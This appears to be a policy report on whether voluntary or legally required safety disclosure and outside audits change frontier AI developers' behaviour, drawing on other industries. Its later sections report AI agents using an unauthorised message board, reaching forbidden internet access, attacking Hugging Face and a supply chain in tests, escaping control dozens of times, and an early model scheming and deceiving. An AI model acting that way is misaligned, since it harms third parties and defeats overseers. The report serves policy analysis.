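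Customers could impose a much larger loss by leaving. Businesses seem to value documentation, since the most transparent companies in the Stanford index sell mainly to businesses. But there seems to be no public case of a frontier developer losing a major customer because of a validator's finding.

Insurers could charge a developer more, or refuse cover, after a bad audit, but so far they have mostly responded to AI risk in general. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion like this gives a careful company no advantage over a careless one. Some insurers have begun to link cover for AI agents to audits, but there is little public evidence that a frontier developer's own premiums depend on audits.

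Governments can make disclosure a condition of sale. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of large language models for documents such as usage policies and model or system cards. This gives developers a commercial reason to produce the documents. But the policy was meant to keep ideological bias out of government AI, and it doesn't require agencies to check whether a card's safety claims are true.

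Investors can sue if a company lies to them about something important. They generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Losses are difficult to prove while the company's value is rising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can act without waiting for investors to sue. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Neither developed frontier models, and a penalty of that size would hardly matter to a company that does.

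For AI developers, the best evidence of a real L comes from the law, including laws that were not written with AI in mind.

### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

No American federal law requires Larkfield to promise an independent check of every model. But if it promises one and doesn't carry it out, it may have broken section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act, has long used section 5 against companies that break their own privacy policies. The FTC has also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary schemes for protecting European personal data.

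To establish deception, the FTC has to prove that a company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people who were behaving reasonably. It also has to prove that the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what those people bought or did. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC could test a promise like "An independent laboratory attacks our filters before every release" against Larkfield's records, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test. A promise to share information with the government might be specific enough but fail on materiality, because few customers choose a chatbot for that reason. The safest response for Larkfield's lawyers is to make promises vaguer or to make fewer of them. A standard with fixed wording would prevent vaguer promises, but only a reason to join the standard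 would keep Larkfield from making fewer.

The usual remedy is a settlement in which the company agrees to stop the deception and accepts an order that often lasts 20 years. The order may require the company to set up a compliance programme and hire an outside assessor. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, but it can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company then violates the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers.

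Facebook accepted an order of this kind in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. In the model's terms, L was small for the first broken promise and very large for the next. The order also required outside assessments every two years, and the assessor Facebook hired reported that the company's privacy controls were working during a period that the later charges covered. Requiring an audit by law doesn't remove the conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

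The FTC is investigating AI developers and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A subpoena only demands evidence, though, and the FTC does not seem to have brought a case over a frontier developer's safety promises. Its chairman also helps lead a White House task force charged with keeping America ahead in AI, so he has reasons to be both strict and lenient.

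California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state is suing under its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports on the incident.

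These are allegations, and a court may reject them. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Legal force adds to voluntary disclosure here because an attorney general can ask a judge to order fuller answers, which METR can't do when a developer redacts its evidence.

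A court could even require independent validation. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted it, OpenAI would have to stop that work if it refused oversight, a much heavier penalty than any fine described here.

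### Laws that turn disclosure into a duty

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have gone beyond general rules against deception and written laws for frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
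| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Every year from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | No general duty, but the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report certain incidents. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. They can redact secrets but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

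As with the Seoul commitments, the developer writes the framework itself, so the state can punish Larkfield only for breaking its own rules, and those rules can be unclear. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. No penalty seems to have followed. Ambiguity makes a violation harder to prove, so a law that enforces a company's own framework gives the company a reason to write it vaguely.

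According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators weakened SB 53 in several ways before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last change mattered within a year, when the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

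Even when an incident must be reported, the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers what happened. KQED, a California public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report an incident, and may never have to report it if it never discovers what happened.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature had approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million.

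These fines are small next to the invented $20 million cost of compliance. Even if Larkfield were certain to receive the maximum fine for one violation in California, it would save $19 million by breaking the law. The fines alone would change its decision only if it expected the maximum fine for each of more than 20 violations. Larkfield may well worry more about legal costs, bad publicity and the documents that come out in court.

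European fines are large enough to matter on their own. If Larkfield had worldwide revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and complying would cost less than the expected fine if the chance of that fine were above 6.7 percent.

### Making the audit itself compulsory

The law Illinois enacted in July 2026 went furthest on audits. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials can ask for the full report.

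The legal requirement fixes several faults of voluntary audits, because a large developer can't decline the audit or hide that it happened. But the developer still hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. According to DLA Piper (2026), the report has to describe whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

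The penalty for skipping the audit is also low. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists failure to obtain an audit among the violations that carry a $1 million fine for a first violation, which is about what Brundage and colleagues think a moderately deep audit costs. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, making the audit cheaper than the fine.

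California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits from 2026. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the July 2025 version of SB 53 delayed an audit requirement until 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry could grow. The final version of SB 53 has no audit requirement.

Two further bills reached Newsom in September 2026. Nair, in the trade outlet Forkast, described SB 813 as a mandate for independent risk assessments and AB 1405 as a set of standards for AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would instead have given developers who volunteered for certification a legal defence if someone sued them over an injury. Crowell & Moring wrote in October that California had just enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, which fits these bills. The laws are too new to have produced any known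 enforcement. Standards would help with auditors' competence, but their effect on developers depends on whether developers must hire an auditor and what happens if the report is bad.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that sets out how developers can meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the riskiest models should generally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

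Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to prove, and the fines give companies a reason to comply. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies, mainly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. They scored companies soon after the code appeared, so the difference may only show that more open companies were more willing to sign. The Commission has been asking developers for information but does not seem to have fined any of them under these rules yet.

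Courts could also find American disclosure laws unconstitutional. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj describes how xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. If xAI wins, developers could use similar arguments against laws on safety disclosures, which might leave only voluntary standards in some areas.

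### How payment disclosure became law in mining

EITI began as a voluntary scheme in 2003, and within ten years the United States and the EU had both passed laws requiring companies to disclose their payments to governments. Under section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, oil, gas and mining companies that report to the SEC must publish these payments by country and project. The Act requires the SEC to follow EITI's guidelines, as far as practicable, in deciding which payments to include.

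The EU passed similar rules in 2013 for large and listed companies in mining, oil, gas and logging, covering payments of €100,000 or more. Companies in Britain, then an EU member, started reporting on their 2015 payments. The American law took much longer to have any effect:

| Year | What happened to section 1504 |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress passed the law |
| 2012 | The SEC issued its first rule |
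| 2013 | A court struck the rule down after an oil industry lawsuit |
| 2016 | The SEC issued a second rule |
| 2017 | Congress repealed the second rule but left the law in place |
| 2020 | The SEC issued a third rule, which let companies combine more of their payments |
| 2024 | Companies published their first reports |

The 14-year delay shows that a law may carry no consequence for companies when it passes. A company that opposed the rule could treat L as zero until 2024, although the statute had been in force since 2010.

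Legal rules also strengthened the voluntary scheme. In 2013 EITI began to require reporting by project, in line with the American and European rules. Companies that already had to collect these figures for a regulator had less reason to object when EITI asked for them.

### A path to law or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary standards often say that the standards help lead to legislation, and there is good evidence that laws copy them. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient, so it had to become mandatory. The law accepts a system card as the required report if it contains the required information. Wan and colleagues say that the European AI Act's transparency requirements drew on their 2023 index, though they are judging the influence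 of their own work.

Legislators may copy a voluntary standard only because they prefer a format companies have already accepted, so copying doesn't prove that the standard made the law come sooner. Using such a format made SB 53 easier to pass and comply with, but it also meant the law left out much that companies hadn't volunteered, such as regular audits. A weak voluntary standard could therefore lead to a weak law.

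The other claim is that companies use voluntary standards to fend off legal requirements. Chevron did something close to this in 2017, when it pointed to its leadership in EITI as Congress repealed the SEC's rule. Yet it was among the companies that refused to report under EITI's American procedures.

When OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, it asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code is backed by fines, but a federal agreement might not have been, and accepting one would have let a voluntary promise replace a legal duty.

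California's SB 53 applies a stricter version of this idea to incident reporting. The state can let a developer follow a federal law, rule or guidance document instead of the state's own reporting rules, if the federal version is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this and then fails to follow the federal document breaks California law, so even federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could carry a penalty.

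After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its position and said in August 2026 that California's law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI now backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make developers embed outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what they find. The bill's effect therefore depends more on its details than on OpenAI's support.

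The White House Accord could lead to binding law or remain voluntary. It says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", with no date or condition. The greater danger is that Congress blocks state laws before it has an effective replacement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal law could displace state rules quickly, while the testing methods and certified assessors it relies on would take years to develop. Until then, developers would face neither state penalties nor working federal checks.

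The record supports both claims, because companies have supported voluntary standards while opposing laws that would have demanded more. Voluntary schemes supplied the wording for later laws, but the push for penalties came mostly from legislators, campaigners and, in OpenAI's case, a public failure. A standard could make delay harder by committing its members to support making the same duties compulsory after a set date, and to publish their lobbying on the subject until then.

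## What other industries show about disclosure and behaviour

Chemical companies, restaurants, water suppliers and mine owners have worked under disclosure rules or voluntary codes that covered only some of them or began on a known date, so researchers could compare what happened with and without each scheme. These comparisons are stronger evidence than anyone has for frontier AI, although most of them concern legally binding rules.

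### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of performance. It called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, and a company could technically comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

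They compared the emissions of members and non-members at 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using figures that American factories must report by law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They also adjusted for each plant's size and line of business.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked like a success without the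 comparison between members and non-members.

One benefit of membership was that a company could point to the code after an accident as evidence that it had not been careless. This protection was most valuable to the companies most likely to have accidents. An undemanding AI standard could likewise attract the worst developers, though a demanding one might keep them away.

King and Lenox acknowledge other explanations. Members may have counted their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The code may also have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. The code also covered matters such as worker safety, which the emissions data did not measure.

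In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said a new management system had replaced the old codes. Outside certification was the obvious remedy, and the association made it compulsory from 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King mentions a federal report that credited his research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

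Later studies make this look too hopeful. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents. Some plants may still have improved, and accidents are rare enough that a small benefit would be hard to detect.

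A likely reason for the disappointing results is that certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system, which is a poor guide to how much it pollutes. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, auditors measured chimney emissions and reported them to a regulator that could close the plant. Larkfield's validator could make the certifiers' mistake by confirming that the company has a procedure for testing its filters without checking whether the filters work.

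The American Chemistry Council now reports on its members' performance every year. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Since 2017, members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45 percent and their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 percent, while the number of facilities reporting those pollutants has grown by 14 percent. To its credit, the council publishes the rise as well as the fall, but neither figure shows what members would have emitted without the programme.

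### Modern slavery statements

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 is legally binding, unlike Responsible Care, but there is very little enforcement. Companies that do business in Britain and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. The Act suggests topics but requires none, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. If a company publishes no statement, the government can ask a court to order one.

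An independent review for the government in 2019, led by the member of Parliament Frank Field, estimated that about 40 percent of eligible companies were not complying at all. It found that the government had never used its power to go to court. The government agreed in 2020 to make the topics compulsory, but in 2024 a House of Lords committee was still calling for that change and for penalties.

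These reviews measured whether companies published statements. They could not show whether the Act had reduced forced labour, which suppliers have strong reasons to hide. But if two in five companies did not publish even a statement of a few pages, the Act probably changed little about how they buy cotton or cocoa. In the compliance model, their loss from getting caught was close to zero.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

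Restaurant grades in Los Angeles are the standard example of disclosure that people can use. Hygiene inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the scores. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From January 1998 a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

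*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. It found that compulsory posting of hygiene grades raised the average hygiene score by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Owners may have made the effort because hygiene began to affect revenue. Confidential tax records showed that before 1998, a change in a restaurant's hygiene made no difference to its revenue. Under compulsory posting, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A restaurants and 0.7 percent at B restaurants, and fell by 1 percent at C restaurants.

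Higher scores could just mean that inspectors had become more lenient now that a bad grade cost the owner money. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that supporters cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61 percent of the policy debates it identified.

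Ho and colleagues also found a serious problem with the evidence that restaurant grades reduced illness in Los Angeles. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26, added laboratory reports of illness, and found a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994 and was dying down when the grades arrived. Its main source seems to have been a single egg farm. Northern California escaped the outbreak, so illness would have fallen faster in Los Angeles than in the rest of the state even if restaurant hygiene had not improved.

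Neighbouring Orange County had no grades, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades that year. They found the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading rules.

Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed in a reply that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such an improvement should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually, whereas in the model it appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader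 and Ho have the better argument, because the outbreak explains both the size and the timing of the fall.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so grades probably did change where people ate, but the evidence no longer shows that they made anyone healthier. Without the hospital result, it is also harder to rule out lenient inspectors as an explanation for the scores. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading in practice. The Transparency Policy Project, the Harvard group that Fung, Graham and Weil directed, notes that these included grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York. If a good grade from Larkfield's validator became commercially valuable, the validator would face similar pressure to grade leniently.

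The Los Angeles study also compared compulsory with voluntary posting, because some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule. Restaurants in those cities received a grade card but did not have to display it. Their scores rose by 3.9 percent, nearly as much as under compulsory posting, although many owners may have expected posting to become compulsory soon. But revenue at B and C restaurants did not do significantly worse than at A restaurants, so there was no clear evidence that customers were penalising poor hygiene where owners could hide their grades.

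In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, began letting restaurants choose whether to disclose their inspection grades. After the change, only 58 percent of inspections led to a grade online, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016). This is evidence against the old argument that firms will disclose without being forced to.

### Water reports and mine records

Unlike diners choosing a restaurant, households usually can't switch water suppliers. A 1996 amendment to the Safe Drinking Water Act requires American suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water rules. Bennear and Olmstead, in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent. Their severe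 health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

Massachusetts may not be typical, and large and small suppliers may have been changing in different ways for other reasons. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) therefore examined the whole country. It also found reductions in violations, and no sign that suppliers achieved them by neglecting standards that customers were less likely to notice.

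It isn't clear why the reports worked. If customer complaints were the reason, suppliers with wealthier or more politically active customers should probably have improved more, but Baker and colleagues found no such differences. Managers may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of mailing every customer a list of their violations. A developer's executives might feel similarly about a report sent to every customer, though probably not about one that is only posted on a website.

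The study of mine safety is the best test of whether it matters where information appears. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records, so the rule only put them where investors would see them.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these 151 owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. According to Woody's summary in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the 151 owners' mines had about 11 percent fewer safety citations per inspection hour and 13 percent fewer injuries after the rule, relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the owners changed how people worked, because better paperwork alone would not have slowed production.

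Investors' reactions seem to have been the reason. An earlier version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 percent when it disclosed an imminent-danger order at one of its mines. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $39 million, far more than most safety fines.

Another event may have affected the owners in the study at about the same time as the new rule. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The mine belonged to a listed company, and other listed owners might have become more careful even without the rule.

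An experiment with restaurant hygiene scores had a similar result to the mine study. San Francisco's scores were already public when the review site Yelp began to show them. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants then fell by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another. A validator's finding about Larkfield might likewise have more effect in a sales contract or a financial filing than on page 150 of a system card.

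### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the existing scheme most like a voluntary AI standard. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or ask them to remove content.

Every few years, an independent assessor examines the policies of each company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and a selection of cases in which the company handled a government demand. The company chooses the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays them. GNI's board, where companies hold about half the seats, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time.

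The public learns the board's decision and can read a summary with examples, many of which do not name the company. The assessors' full reports stay confidential. In the round of assessments GNI published in 2020, the board found that all 11 companies it reviewed met the test of "good-faith efforts". They may all have deserved to pass, but the bar is low, and a reader can't tell a company that barely passed from one that did very well.

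Secrecy has also limited what assessors can see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from technology companies. It said it could no longer trust the process when the law prevented companies from telling other members about secret surveillance orders. The assessments were therefore weakest on these orders, which worried many users most.

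GNI's reports describe improvements inside companies, such as more systematic reviews of human rights risks. These are plausible, and an assessor's questions could easily prompt them. But no study seems to compare how members and similar non-members respond to governments, so it is unclear whether GNI changed its members' conduct or only recorded what large companies were already starting to do.

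### What the successful schemes had in common

| Scheme | Common measure of performance | Who could react | Loss for poor performers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None; companies set their own targets | The trade association | None in practice | No faster fall in emissions |
| Modern slavery statements | None | Campaigners, investors, the government | None in practice | Widespread non-compliance; effect on forced labour unknown |
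| Hygiene grades | Inspection score | Diners | Lost revenue | Higher scores; health benefit unproven |
| Water reports | Legal limits on contaminants | Customers, who could complain but not leave | Probably embarrassment | Fewer violations |
| Mine records | Citations and injuries | Investors | Lower company value | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Global Network Initiative | None that the public can see | GNI's board | None so far | Unknown |

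The three schemes with good evidence of changed behaviour all used measures that the disclosing companies had not invented. Frontier AI mostly lacks such measures, because developers choose their own safety tests and training compute is a poor guide to danger. Counts of security incidents might work better, as long as a standard defined an incident and a validator looked for any that a company had missed.

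Diners' ability to choose another restaurant helped, but such choice was not essential, since water suppliers improved even though their customers could not switch. Business customers can switch AI developers much more easily than a household can change its water supplier, but they may not want to. A diner who ignores a C grade risks getting food poisoning, whereas a company that buys Larkfield's model bears only a tiny share of the risk that a stranger will use it to make a weapon. Some customers might even prefer weaker filters, because strict ones also refuse harmless requests.

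The mines are a better comparison in this respect, because investors reacted to dangers that threatened other people. They probably reacted because unsafe mines lead to fines, lawsuits and stoppages. Investors in Larkfield would have the same reason to react only if they expected unsafe models to cost the company money. Even then, a privately held developer has no daily share price that would show their reaction.

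The timing of disclosure matters more for AI than it did for water utilities. A utility's report on last year's violations is still useful when the same managers run the same pipes. AI developers replace their models within months, so an annual report on a model's filters may describe a model that customers no longer use. Information about the company, such as who can access its model weights, should stay relevant for longer.

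Frontier AI falls furthest short on the condition that poor performers lose something, because the penalties are still weak or untested. In the three successful cases, disclosure also supplemented existing government inspections or legal limits. There is much less evidence that disclosure works without them.

American nuclear power companies provide the most encouraging example of self-regulation. King and Lenox cite research that credits the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with great success in reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute twice gave its own critical assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Like the nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few enough that they could watch each other closely. But regulation had reduced competition between the nuclear companies, while AI developers are racing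 each other. American AI developers also have no regulator with the Commission's powers.

Even if an AI standard worked, it would be hard to tell. King and Lenox studied emissions instead of accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company, and the worst AI disasters should be rarer still. They could compare members with non-members only because the law required every large factory to report its emissions. A voluntary AI standard would collect data only from its members, so researchers could not make the same comparison unless other developers also had to report a few basic figures, such as their security incidents.

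## Whether disclosure and outside checks have changed developers' decisions

In 2025 and 2026, frontier developers repaired safeguards, paused training and cancelled a release. It is harder to show that a disclosure or an outside finding prompted these changes, because developers also respond to accidents, competitors and their own tests.

A decision counts as changed in this section only if the disclosure or finding came first, a statement from the developer or good records link the two, and the developer would probably have decided differently without it. Suppose a validator reports on Monday that a model's filters fail, and the developer postpones the model on Friday. If the developer's own testers had found the fault a week earlier and its managers had already agreed to wait, the validator's finding was correct but did not change the decision.

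### What outside testers found

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version. Apollo objected to the model's tendency to "scheme" and deceive, according to *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude* (Wiggers, 2025). Anthropic released a later version instead. But it wrote in the model's system card that Apollo's findings did not generally apply to the final model and largely matched what its own staff had seen in early versions. If so, Anthropic would probably have changed the model without Apollo's advice.

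A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. The commenter thought far worse of companies that neither admit such risks nor guard against them. Anthropic got bad headlines because it published Apollo's advice, and a developer that kept similar advice private would have avoided them.

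The clearest changes followed work by two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic worked with both voluntarily, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and tested the released version by attacking it. It found new vulnerabilities, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said one weakness the two bodies found led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them.

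These cases probably pass the test. The companies themselves credit the outside findings, and without them the repairs would at least have come later. The same may be true of the holes that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring during their pilot. But the companies had little reason to resist. OpenAI did not want a security hole in ChatGPT Agent, and closing it took little effort. Such repairs are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a finding threatened a planned release.

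AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found that, for some kinds of harmful request, the effort experts needed to get past safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Outside testing may have helped strengthen safeguards, but developers were also working on them, and serious gaps remain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a single method that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

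GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because AISI's result could have counted against releasing it. In simulated cybersecurity tasks before the model's public release, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and signs that the tasks were simulated may have changed the model's behaviour.

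By contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of the company's simulated tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and released it on 3 September. The two tests differ enough that both results could be right, but customers couldn't compare them at launch because AISI didn't publish its result until 28 September. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew AISI's result before the launch and released the model anyway, or learned of it too late to affect the decision.

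### What moved OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to much more expensive decisions than any of these repairs.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then fixes some flaws and resumes testing |
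| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents were responsible, then says so publicly |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood agree with OpenAI on the scope of an investigation |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra has critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
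| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |

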